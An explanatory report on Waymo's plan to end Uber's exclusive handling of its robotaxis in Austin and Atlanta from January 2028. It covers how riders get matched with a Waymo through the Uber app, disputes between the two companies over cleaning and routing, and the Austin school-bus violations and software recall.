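# Waymo's plan to end Uber's exclusive robotaxi service in Austin and Atlanta

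## What Waymo announced, and when

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to let people in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, order its cars in its own app from January 2028. Today they can order one only through the Uber app. Uber expects to keep offering Waymo rides in both cities until at least May 2028, so riders should be able to use either app for the first few months.

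Waymo develops autonomous vehicles (AVs), meaning vehicles that need no human driver, and runs them as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. It has roughly 4,000 vehicles in the United States and makes more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Waymo was valued at $126 billion after a financing round in February 2026, according to *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026). Uber runs a ride-hailing app that assigns ride requests to human drivers or robotaxis. It relies on other companies for the self-driving technology. TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* reports that Uber hopes to become the app people open for both driverless and human-driven rides.

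Waymo already offers direct booking through its own app in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other places. Austin and Atlanta work differently because of a September 2024 deal with Uber. Waymo (2024) announced then that it would bring its service to the two cities "only on the Uber app", and that Uber would manage and dispatch a fleet of electric Jaguars that would grow to hundreds of cars. This exclusivity is a condition of the contract and makes Uber the only app that offers Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta. Both companies have advertised it. Waymo uses the same wording for both cities on a page for riders, and Uber described the Austin rides as "also exclusively available on Uber" in its statement on the Atlanta launch.

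The exclusivity seems to bind Uber too. In July 2026, an Uber spokesperson referred to "Waymo's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta" and said that its end would let Uber launch with other AV companies there. This suggests that Waymo is the only robotaxi supplier Uber may use in the two cities, just as Uber is the only app Waymo may use. News coverage has mostly focused on the restriction on Waymo.

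### The July notice and the November interview

The plan became public on Friday 24 July 2026, when the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Waymo was considering ending its partnership with Uber and had discussed this internally. It also reported that Waymo had already notified Uber that it intended to enter Austin and Atlanta independently in January 2028. Unlike the notification, the internal discussions are still known only from unnamed sources. Mandayam and Rooprai summarised the story for Reuters the same day but could not verify it or immediately reach either company.

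The notice is better supported because Uber, which received it, confirmed it through a spokesperson to CNBC and Bloomberg that same Friday (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). TTNews quotes the spokesperson as saying that Waymo had given notice that it would launch its own app in the two cities "alongside their existing deployment with Uber". The companies had already ended a separate arrangement in Phoenix, as Reuters reported at the end of June (*Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*, 2026), so some readers took the new report as the next step in a general break.

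Waymo itself was less specific. Its representative did not immediately answer questions on the day, but a statement followed. The Motley Fool's *Is Waymo's Latest Announcement Bad News for Uber?* quotes it at the greatest length, taking it from the trade paper Automotive News. Waymo said it believed in "a vibrant and collaborative AV ecosystem" that gives riders "a choice in how they experience this technology", and called this essential to its vision of making "the Waymo app and the safety of our technology" available everywhere. The quoted words mention the Waymo app, which was probably their purpose, but they give no date or city and do not mention Uber. In July, the details of what would happen in January 2028 came only from Uber and the Financial Times.

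On 4 August, The Motley Fool discussed what the plan could mean for Uber's shareholders. Later that month, Smart Cities Dive reported, citing "multiple media reports", that the partnership would end in 2028.

On 4 November, Bloomberg reported an interview that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, had given to the programme The Circuit with Emily Chang. Her on-the-record explanation of the decision was new, but the notice, the two cities, the separate app and the January date had all been public for more than three months. Several outlets mistook the interview for the announcement. Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026), published a day later, describes Waymo as "officially" confirming the end of the exclusive partnership and credits the announcement to Mawakana.

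### January 2028 and May 2028

Waymo intends to begin direct booking in January 2028, before its current contract with Uber expires in May 2028. Much of the confusion about the plan comes from mixing up these two dates.

Mandayam and Rooprai describe January as the point "when their contract permits" Waymo to enter the two cities on its own, and Vimal, who gives the fullest account of the Financial Times report, says much the same. If that is right, Waymo is not breaking the contract. The contract appears to let exclusivity end some months before the rest of the agreement, and Waymo has told Uber that it will start its own service then. During those months, a person in Austin could order a Waymo through either company's app.

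| Period | Waymo rides in the Uber app | Waymo rides in the Waymo app | Other companies' robotaxis in the Uber app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2028 | Yes | No | Not allowed, going by Uber's statement |
| January to May 2028 | Yes | Planned | Allowed |
| After May 2028 | Nothing announced | Planned | Allowed |

Some of the November coverage gives a different impression. Slashdot's headline says Waymo is cutting ties with Uber. Ubergizmo says the "exclusive partnership" will conclude in January 2028, and treats May as a previous end date that Waymo has brought forward by five months. The confusion comes partly from the phrase "end an exclusive partnership", which can mean ending the partnership or only its exclusivity. The July reports support only the second meaning for January. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028*, a short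 summary of the Financial Times story, says that Waymo will enter in January and that Uber will offer Waymo's services until May. TTNews and Vimal also distinguish the two dates. Ubergizmo itself reports, further down, that Uber intends to keep carrying Waymo's cars for as long as the companies have an agreement.

The May date deserves some caution because it comes from Uber, and accounts of what Uber said vary a little. Vimal reports that Uber expects to offer Waymo rides "until" May 2028, while TTNews reports that the cars will stay on the platform "through at least" that month. The second version allows for a renewal, a possibility Uber presumably wants people to keep in mind. TTNews also reports that Uber referred to the *current* fleet, so the date may not apply to cars that Waymo brings to Austin or Atlanta later. Waymo could in principle leave the existing fleet with Uber and reserve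 new vehicles for its own app, though no one has reported that it intends to.

Vimal reports that Waymo plans at first to offer direct booking alongside Uber, modeled on its arrangement with Uber's rival Lyft in Nashville, but has not ruled out a complete separation. The overlap in early 2028 may therefore not last. Headlines about a full break are premature and have the wrong month, though such a break may still happen.

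### Waymo's reasons

Mawakana began by explaining that riders did not know which car would come. "In the early days", Mawakana said, Waymo took partners because it lacked scale, and whether a rider got one of its cars was "a little bit of a crapshoot". Slashdot's own summary said Mawakana used "crapshoot" to describe "the current Uber experience". Ubergizmo used "lottery" instead, a word that does not appear in Bloomberg's quotation.

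The remark is milder in context. Mawakana was explaining, in the past tense, why Waymo had worked with partners when it was smaller and what the drawback had been. In the same interview, Mawakana called "learning and partnering with Uber" a "really important part of our journey". The remark does not read like an attack on Uber, and Mawakana had good reason to avoid one because Waymo's contract with Uber had eighteen months left.

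Still, the people who read the remark as a complaint about the present were pointing to a real problem. Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), dated the same day as the Financial Times story, says that people who request an eligible ride "may be matched" with a Waymo. In matching, Uber's platform chooses which car or driver serves a request, and in Austin and Atlanta it can still choose a human driver.

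Mawakana also cited growing demand for one consistent service in a single app, especially among people from San Francisco and other markets where Waymo takes bookings directly. Someone who uses the Waymo app at home can't use it to book a ride in Austin. They have to request one through Uber, which might not send a Waymo. Waymo also wants to deal with riders directly: "It's important for us to have that relationship with the rider", Mawakana said, adding that riders in those markets had asked for it.

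The first of these reasons does not require a separate app, because Uber could in principle remove the uncertainty by adding a button for requesting only a robotaxi. According to Ubergizmo, Uber told Bloomberg that leaving out this option was Waymo's decision. That is Uber's account at second hand, and the coverage has not included a response from Waymo. If Uber is right, Waymo was partly responsible for the gamble Mawakana described, and the case for a separate app depends more on the other reasons. With such a button, a visitor from San Francisco would still need a second app, and Uber would still take the booking.

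EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) reports Mawakana as saying that Waymo first turned to Uber because its platform could connect the service with a broad base of riders. Waymo needs that help less than it did in 2024, because it now makes half a million trips a week and has launched in most of its recent cities through its own app. Mawakana came close to saying this with the remark "we didn't have the scale."

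The sources behind the July report gave a less courteous account. One said the companies were "pursuing diverging objectives", and the report described complaints from both sides about service, safety and money, as well as a disagreement over how the law should treat robotaxis. None of this appears in the parts of the interview that Bloomberg reported. Both accounts can be true, since Waymo may want its own customers and also be unhappy with how Uber looks after its cars, though the first reason is more comfortable to give in a televised interview.

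### Uber's response

Uber said in July that the end of exclusivity frees both companies. The change would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities", the spokesperson said, "which we will be prepared to do". That is a fair reading of the agreement if exclusivity does bind both sides. From January 2028, Uber could offer a competitor's robotaxis in the same app as Waymo's, which would still be there under the old contract. The spokesperson did not name a supplier. The statement was clearly meant for investors as well as riders, on a day when Uber's shares fell by more than 4%.

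Uber also denied opposing AVs or trying to delay them, Vimal reports, and argued that hybrid networks "get the technology to consumers sooner". A hybrid network is Uber's term for a platform that offers both human drivers and robotaxis. This is Uber's own business model, so its argument is hardly neutral. Mawakana presented the mix of drivers and robotaxis as a source of uncertainty for riders, while Uber presents it as the way to get robotaxis to more people early.

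Uber's tone towards Waymo has otherwise stayed friendly. According to StatementDog's *優步 (UBER) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary in Chinese of the August earnings call, Uber's management still described Waymo as an important partner and said that it would add more AV companies to depend less on any one of them. In November Uber repeated that it would keep listing Waymo rides while the agreement remains in effect, which commits it to very little beyond its existing contract.

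### What neither company has announced

The main unknown is what happens after May 2028. Neither Waymo nor Uber has announced a renewal, a new non-exclusive contract or a final date for Waymo rides in the Uber app. Uber's phrase "at least" and Waymo's refusal to rule out a full separation fit any of these outcomes.

The companies have also not explained publicly how the service would work in the months before May. If both apps take bookings at once, it is unclear which cars would serve which app, or whether a single fleet would serve both. The companies have not said whether Uber would look after the cars that people book through Waymo, or whether Waymo would bring in another fleet operator, the company that cleans, charges, repairs and parks the vehicles. Nor have they given a day in January or a number of cars, or said whether a trip would cost the same in both apps. The reports do not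 give the date on which Waymo sent its notice, only that Uber had it by 24 July.

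## How riders get a Waymo through the Uber app

People in Austin and Atlanta who want a Waymo order an ordinary Uber ride, such as an UberX, and wait to see whether Uber offers them one. They can decline the offer and take a human driver instead, but they can't insist on a Waymo.

### From the 2024 agreement to late 2026

When Waymo and Uber announced the Austin and Atlanta deal in September 2024, they were already working together in Phoenix. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said tens of thousands of people had taken driverless trips there through the partnership. Under the new deal, Uber would look after the cars in depots, while Waymo stayed responsible for the driving system, roadside assistance and some rider support. Waymo was making more than 100,000 trips a week at the time, across San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

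Direct booking would not be entirely new to Austin in 2028. In the same announcement, Waymo said it would soon let a limited number of early riders there use its own app, then move the service fully to Uber's app in 2025. In February 2025, Uber opened an "interest list" for Austin, and Axios (2025) reported that joining it would make people more likely to get a Waymo.

Uber opened the Austin service on 4 March 2025, in 37 square miles running from Hyde Park through Downtown to Montopolis (Uber, 2025). The companies had promised "early 2025" for both cities, but the Atlanta service did not open until 24 June. It started with 65 square miles, including Downtown, Buckhead and Capitol View, according to *Atlanta* (2025), the launch announcement by Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility. Austin had 100 Waymos when Atlanta opened with dozens (Reuters, *Uber, Waymo launch autonomous ride-hailing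 service in Atlanta*, 2025). Uber told Axios that Atlanta's fleet could number in the hundreds within months (*Self-driving Waymos for Uber users arrive in Atlanta*, 2025).

Waymo expanded first in Austin, enlarging its service area to 90 square miles in July 2025. Reuters' *Waymo expands coverage in Austin, Texas, as robotaxi competition heats up* (2025) described the expansion as an attempt to protect Waymo's lead from rivals such as Tesla. Tesla had expanded its own Austin service days earlier, according to Axios' *Waymo expands Austin service area* (2025). By April 2026 Waymo had 300 cars in the city, and they had driven 10.7 million miles there without a human driver, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026).

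Atlanta's service area seems to have stayed the same for most of its first year. Electrek (2026) still estimated it at about 65 square miles in April 2026. Waymo announced larger areas for both cities in May, ahead of the football World Cup. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives the most recent figures, for 1 September, reproduced from a Bloomberg breakdown.

| Date | Austin, square miles | Austin, cars | Atlanta, square miles | Atlanta, cars | Source |
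|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 37 | No figure | Not open | Not open | Uber |
| June 2025 | 37 | 100 | 65 | Dozens | Maredia, Reuters |
| July 2025 | 90 | Over 100 | No new figure | No new figure | Reuters |
| April 2026 | 130 | 300 | About 65 | No figure | Axios, Electrek |
| September 2026 | 150 | Over 300 | Over 100 | Over 200 | Herger |

For a rider, the number of cars per square mile matters more than the size of the fleet. Austin had about 2.7 Waymos per square mile in June 2025 and about 1.1 a month later, because the service area more than doubled while the fleet barely changed. The expansion gave more people a chance of getting a Waymo, but probably made it less likely for those who already lived inside the old boundary. Waymo later added cars, and by September 2026 Austin and Atlanta each had roughly two per square mile. By Herger's figures, San Francisco has about 3.6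 and Los Angeles about 7.5. These densities are rough because most of the fleet counts are minimums.

Austin and Atlanta together have a little over 500 of Waymo's cars, about an eighth of its fleet. Neither city was among the five where Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in late October 2026, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), published the same day, reported that Tesla's cars had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. Waymo may have less reason to expand where Uber takes the booking. But it tripled its Austin fleet in less than a year under the same exclusivity, so the two cities' absence from the October expansion may only reflect timing.

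### One ride, step by step

Riders who want a Waymo can set a preference in the latest version of the Uber app. According to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*, the preference is under Account > Settings > Ride Preferences > "Autonomous vehicles", and turning it on is supposed to bring "more Waymo rides".

The rider then requests a trip in the usual way. Uber can send a Waymo to riders who choose UberX, Uber Electric (which some of the instructions still call Uber Green), Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric, but not to those who choose UberXL, UberX Share or Uber Premier. The cars are Jaguar I-PACEs, and up to four passengers can sit anywhere except the driver's seat.

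The trip also has to qualify. When the Atlanta service opened, Uber excluded any trip that started or ended outside the service area, according to its announcement, quoted by TipRanks. Uber also doesn't offer Waymos for trips to or from either city's main airport, or to teen accounts. *Tips & Tricks for Matching with a Waymo on Uber*, an Atlanta guide from It's America Events, also advises riders to avoid trips with several stops and trips booked ahead through Uber Reserve. In April 2026, Waymo was testing on Austin's freeways and at the airport with specialists behind the wheel, but it would not tell Axios when it would offer freeway or airport trips to the public.

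If Uber finds a suitable Waymo, a pop-up appears and the rider must select "Accept ride" before the car sets off. According to Uber, a rider who declines or doesn't respond automatically gets a human driver. The Atlanta guide therefore tells riders to keep the app open after they request a trip.

A rider who requests an UberX and accepts a Waymo pays the same fare as for an UberX with a driver. Waymo tells riders they don't need to tip, so the trip is cheaper for anyone who normally tips.

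When the car arrives, its roof dome shows the rider's initials. The rider checks the number plate against the app, taps "Unlock car" and gets in. Another button opens the trunk. The car waits seven minutes for someone to board, and longer if the rider has reached it but needs time to settle in. The rider also starts the trip from the Uber app. During the ride, passengers can control the music and temperature on a Waymo screen inside the car, and get help through that screen or the Uber app. Uber asks for a rating afterwards and handles lost property.

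Austin riders rated their Waymo trips an average of 4.9 stars in June 2025, Maredia reported. All of them had agreed to ride in one, so the score is weak evidence of how the wider public would rate the service.

Uber's instructions are unclear about whether riders must turn on the preference to get a Waymo. Under the July 2026 version, riders will "need to opt in and accept the match", and Uber's Austin page describes matches for people who have "already opted in". But the Austin page also presents the preference as a way to boost one's chances, which suggests that riders can get a Waymo without it. Axios reported at the Atlanta launch that the cars were open to "any and all Uber users". In the original Austin announcement, "opt in" seems to mean accepting a particular car. Either way, turning on the preference improves a rider's chances of getting a Waymo.

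### Why the preference is not a guarantee

Riders can refuse a Waymo and be sure of a human driver, but they can't refuse a human driver and be sure of a Waymo. Uber says on its Austin page that "you can't directly request" a Waymo, although its own FAQ gives "Yes" as the answer to whether riders can choose between the two.

Waymo says it can't guarantee a match every time because its fleet covers a limited area and requests close to an available car get priority. Even within that area, a car may be unavailable to a new rider because it is carrying someone else, charging or too far away.

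Human drivers also compete for each request. Suppose someone in Hyde Park orders an UberX when the nearest free Waymo is nine minutes away and the nearest driver is two. A platform that wants to keep waits short will probably send the driver, even if the rider has set a preference for Waymo. If both were four minutes away, the preference might decide which one Uber sends. Uber doesn't tell riders how much weight it gives the preference or how many extra minutes of waiting it will accept to honour it.

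The setting may also help less as more riders switch it on. It can't add cars to the road, so it presumably gives riders who use it priority over those who don't, and would do little for anyone if everybody in Austin switched it on.

### A worked example

Mawakana's "crapshoot" description is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose each request has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of bringing a Waymo, independent of other requests.

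On average, a rider would need 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 requests to get a Waymo. That doesn't mean five requests are enough. The chance that all five fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one Waymo is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

One rider in three would still not have gotten a Waymo after five requests. After ten requests, the chance of having gotten at least one would be 89%. That may be tolerable for a resident who uses Uber every week, but a visitor who takes two rides in a weekend would have only a 36% chance of getting a Waymo.

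Real requests are not independent, because the same person tends to make the same trips. Suppose that half of Austin's riders live and work in the middle of the service area and have a 40% chance of getting a Waymo on each request, while the other half have a regular trip that ends just outside the boundary and have no chance. The average chance is still 20%. After five requests, 92% of the central riders and none of the others would have had a Waymo, or 46% overall, compared with 67% if every rider had a 20% chance each time. The average of five requests to get a Waymo is also misleading, because central riders would need an average of 2.5 and the others would never get one.

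Requests made close together are also made under similar conditions. If a concert has just ended and every nearby Waymo is busy, cancelling and requesting again a minute later will probably bring the same result. Over a longer period, the chance of getting a Waymo changes as the company adds cars or expands the service area.

### What the measured share shows

The best-known figure from Austin is also about 20%, but it measures Waymo's share of Uber rides in the city in the last week of March 2025, less than a month after the launch. The market research firm YipitData calculated the share from customers' e-mail receipts, and Human Progress quotes Bloomberg's report of it.

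This figure is a share of rides, and the chance that a given request brought a Waymo could have been higher or lower. Government Technology describes it as a share of all Uber trips in Austin. If so, it includes airport runs, large cars and trips across the suburbs that no Waymo could have served, and the rate for eligible requests must have been higher. The share of requests that brought a Waymo offer would be higher still, because a rider who turned one down would appear in the receipts as an ordinary Uber customer. For someone who had left the preference off, though, the chance may have been well below the average.

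The figure is also out of date. Austin's service area has quadrupled since then, and its fleet has at least tripled from the 100 cars it had in June 2025. Neither company gives riders a current match rate.

YipitData also found that Waymo completed over 80% more driverless rides in the first 27 days in its Austin zone than in the early days of its San Francisco service, where people had to use Waymo's own app. This supports Uber's argument that an established ride-hailing platform fills robotaxis sooner. But it is weaker evidence than it looks because San Francisco launched first, and Government Technology suggests people may have grown more familiar with driverless cars in the meantime.

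In San Francisco, Waymo had 25% of the market, against 55% for Uber and 20% for Lyft, in YipitData figures running to May 2025 that Platform Aeronaut's *Waymo+Uber Market Dynamics as Tesla Tests the Robotaxi Waters* discusses. Waymo's riders there had chosen to open its app and usually paid extra. Its Austin share is a less clear sign of demand, because it depends on which cars Uber offered as well as on how many people accepted them.

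### Waits and prices in an app with only Waymos

Riders who order through Waymo's own app know what kind of car will come, but they may wait longer when cars are scarce because the app has no human drivers to fall back on.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1 ÷ (2√*d*), where *d* is the number of free cars per square mile. In a city with two Waymos per square mile, about the density in Austin, *d* is 1 when half the cars are free, and the nearest is half a mile away on average. If only one in eight is free on a busy evening, *d* falls to 0.25 and the distance doubles to a mile. The shares of free cars are invented, and real cars have to follow streets and sit in traffic, but the pattern should hold roughly. On the busy evening, a rider using Waymo's app would wait about twice as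 long, while a rider using Uber's app would probably get a human driver after a roughly normal wait.

Data from San Francisco show a similar pattern. Obi (2026), which runs a ride-hailing price-comparison app, compared Waymo, Uber, Lyft and Tesla in the Bay Area by simulating 94,348 ride requests between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Particle News. The average wait was 3.15 minutes for an Uber, 5.14 for a Lyft, 5.74 for a Waymo and 15.32 for a Tesla, which still had a human safety driver on board. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) attributed Tesla's longer wait to its much smaller fleet of fewer than 200 cars.

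Waymo's average wait had risen from 4.28 minutes the previous April, TechCrunch reported. Yet Sherwood News reported from the same study that Waymo's waits outside peak hours had fallen and were now often comparable to Uber's and Lyft's. Both can be true if waits at busy times got much longer, as one would expect from a fleet with no human drivers to call on. These are estimated arrival times for simulated requests, so they don't measure how long riders actually waited. They also don't carry over directly to Austin or Atlanta, where Waymo has fewer cars per square mile and demand may be quite different.

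Waymo's prices in San Francisco were on average 12.7% higher than Uber's and 27.3% higher than Lyft's. For mid-length trips, Waymo cost only 2% more per kilometre than Uber. Sherwood News put Waymo's earlier premium over conventional ride-hailing at 30% to 40%, and said the gap had narrowed because Waymo lowered its prices and its rivals raised theirs.

Riders in Austin and Atlanta don't pay this premium, because Uber charges the same fare whichever car comes. At San Francisco's average premium, a $20 Uber trip would cost about $22.50 in a Waymo. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies compared Tesla's service with Waymo's in Austin in early 2026 and found Tesla's cheaper, according to Finviz. Since Waymo and ordinary Uber rides cost the same there, that suggests Tesla was also cheaper than an ordinary Uber ride.

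## Who runs the cars, and the disputes over service

Waymo owns the cars in Austin and Atlanta and supplies the system that drives them. Uber assigns them to riders and is responsible for cleaning, charging and repairing them. By 2026 each company was reportedly complaining about how the other did its part. Most of these complaints come from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The most serious problem is better documented, with school district and federal records showing that Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

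### The division of work

Under the 2024 deal, as Uber and Waymo announced it, Uber runs the depots and Waymo handles the driving, roadside assistance and some rider support. Quartz's report on the Atlanta launch, *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city*, adds that Uber charges the cars and Waymo monitors them in real time.

A regulatory filing shows that Waymo owns the cars. In December 2025 Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it owned all 3,067 vehicles running the recalled versions of its fifth-generation driving software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Jaguars in Austin use that generation of the system, and those in Atlanta presumably do too.

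Just Auto reports that Uber oversees the fleet with a partner called Avomo. The trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech describes Avomo as a Spanish fleet operator, part of the Moove Cars group, that maintains, charges and cleans the cars in Austin and Atlanta. Citing an announcement of 2 June 2026 about a partnership in Madrid, AV Fleet Tech also reports that Avomo has a team of more than 200 managing about 400 autonomous vehicles across the two cities. Avomo's role is fairly clear, though the evidence comes from the trade press, and it is uncertain how much of the work Uber does itself.

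| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Owning the cars | Waymo |
| Driving, testing and real-time monitoring | Waymo |
| Helping stranded cars | Waymo |
| Taking bookings and matching riders with cars | Uber |
| Answering riders | Both: Waymo's support team during the ride, Uber for lost property |
| Cleaning, charging, repairs and depots | Uber, through Avomo |

In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces on a back seat, and worse. Uber has no part in Waymo's San Francisco service, so dirty cars are not limited to the partnership. Any robotaxi company has to manage without a driver to notice a mess between trips.

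### Why the division causes trouble

Riders see a single service, but someone who orders an UberX and finds a dirty seat has booked through Uber, is sitting in a Waymo and depends on Avomo's cleaners. That rider will probably blame Waymo or Uber, and is unlikely to have heard of Avomo. Waymo may already know about the seat, since it tells riders that the cameras inside its cars help it check for cleanliness and find lost items. But in Austin and Atlanta it has to rely on Uber to get the car cleaned or return a lost phone.

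Uber also can't change the software that drives the cars. If a Waymo breaks the law with an Uber customer on board, Uber can apologise, refund the fare or stop offering the cars.

The word "routing" appears in accounts of the companies' disputes without much explanation. It could cover both where a car waits for its next passenger after a drop-off and which streets it takes to get there. Uber dispatches the fleet, so it probably has a large say in where empty cars go. Waymo's system handles the driving. Neither company has explained publicly which of them chooses the streets, so it is hard to assign blame when a car ends up somewhere it shouldn't.

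### Cleaning, routing and deployment

According to Just Auto's summary of a July 2026 Financial Times report, unnamed sources said that Waymo complained about dirty cars and poor routing in both Austin and Atlanta. They said Uber complained that Waymo's deployment was limited, that its cars became unavailable in bad weather, and that the financial terms were unsatisfactory. The companies have also lobbied for different robotaxi laws, so people close to either one had reasons to make the other look bad.

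The cleaning complaint is the hardest to check. Just Auto includes no specific reply from Uber, and neither company publishes inspection results. Uber reported a 4.9-star rating for Austin in June 2025, which doesn't suggest widespread dirt, but that was more than a year before the complaint surfaced, when the fleet was about a third of its present size. Cars could have become dirtier as the depots got busier.

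The routing complaint has one public example, in Atlanta, which is described below.

Whether Uber's complaint about deployment is fair depends on what Uber meant. Waymo has supplied the hundreds of cars that the companies promised in 2024, but the two cities still have only a small share of Waymo's fleet. TTNews reports that Waymo announced no new city for the Uber app between the Atlanta launch in June 2025 and July 2026, while it launched its own app in six more cities. Uber may also have wanted trips to the airports, which Waymo's cars in the two cities don't yet serve. Waymo doesn't seem to have answered the complaint publicly.

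The weather complaint is plausible, because Waymo runs the driving system and would presumably decide when conditions are too bad for it. Rain also tends to increase demand for rides, so Uber would lose the cars when it needed them most. The published accounts don't give dates or numbers, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### The Atlanta cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta's Buckhead area, complained that empty Waymos kept driving in, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV that about 50 cars had come through between six and seven in the morning. Another said the same thing was happening in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area".

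Video confirms the behaviour but not the neighbour's count. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes footage of more than a dozen Jaguars going in and out. Bernabe (2026), in *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac*, describes cars circling and heading back up the street. Later accounts are more dramatic. Just Auto says dozens of vehicles "blocked" the street, and IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, says the cars got lost as a group. In the footage as FOX 5 and Bernabe describe it, the cars could find their way out but, strangely, kept coming.

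Waymo told FOX 5 that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that this shouldn't disturb residents. It also said it had already worked with its "fleet partner to address this routing behavior". It didn't name the partner, which could be Uber or Avomo, or say why the cars had gone to Battleview Drive or how many were involved.

The Financial Times's sources said more bluntly in July that Uber was responsible for routing the cars. This fits Waymo's statement, since Waymo would have had little reason to call in a partner over a fault entirely in its own software. But the sources were anonymous, and Just Auto's summary includes no answer from Uber. Even if Uber chose a bad waiting place, Waymo was monitoring the fleet in real time and could presumably have noticed dozens of its cars making the same pointless loop. Most likely, Uber's instructions sent the cars there and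 neither company stopped them until the neighbours complained.

### The school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too soon.

Waymo said in its recall filing that its cars had passed stopped school buses because of a software change. The driving system is designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed software that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus.

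NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus as children got off. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin Independent School District, whose buses carry cameras that record passing cars, was not reassured. On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began. In one case, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said software updates were in place to solve the problem. Waymo's filing shows that the updates only began that day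 and took twelve more days to reach every car. Some of the five violations may therefore have involved cars still running the old software. If so, Waymo reassured the district too early, but the updates had not necessarily failed.

The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars during both rush hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Education Week (2026) reported that the Atlanta district made a similar request. Uber presumably could have stopped offering Waymos during those hours whatever Waymo decided.

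On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall for software it had finished updating more than three weeks earlier. The Financial Times's sources say that Uber contacted Waymo about the Austin incidents that month. IT之家 describes this as a letter. The message and any reply remain private, so it is unclear whether Uber asked for anything in particular.

The violations continued, and the best-documented one happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety changes. Just before eight in the morning, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street stopped for a bus that was picking up students. Its system then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars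 from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

Waymo's November correction addressed a different failure, in which cars moved off to avoid blocking a bus. This car had stopped and was waiting for advice, and it moved off because a human agent gave it the wrong answer, though better software might have made it unnecessary to ask.

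Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, which gives some support to Waymo's argument that human drivers are no better. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses and none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Testing the comparison would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus and how often each fails to wait. The published counts include only the failures, and they don't all measure the same thing.

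| When | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Violations recorded by the Austin district since the school year began | Austin ISD |
| 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the software fault, all before 15 November | NHTSA |
| January 2026 | 24 | The Austin district's updated total | Ekbatani |
| November 2026 | 6 | Violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools | Bot Mutiny |

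The January total comes from *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Many later reports use the older figure of 19.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and named the school district and Waymo as parties, but not Uber. Talk 1370 reported that in the spring the agency added another Austin case, from 25 March, in which a Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman counted two failed fixes by Waymo and asked how anyone could trust the company the next time it said a problem was solved. Koopman also pointed out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses, either of which would have been less drastic than the shutdown the district wanted.

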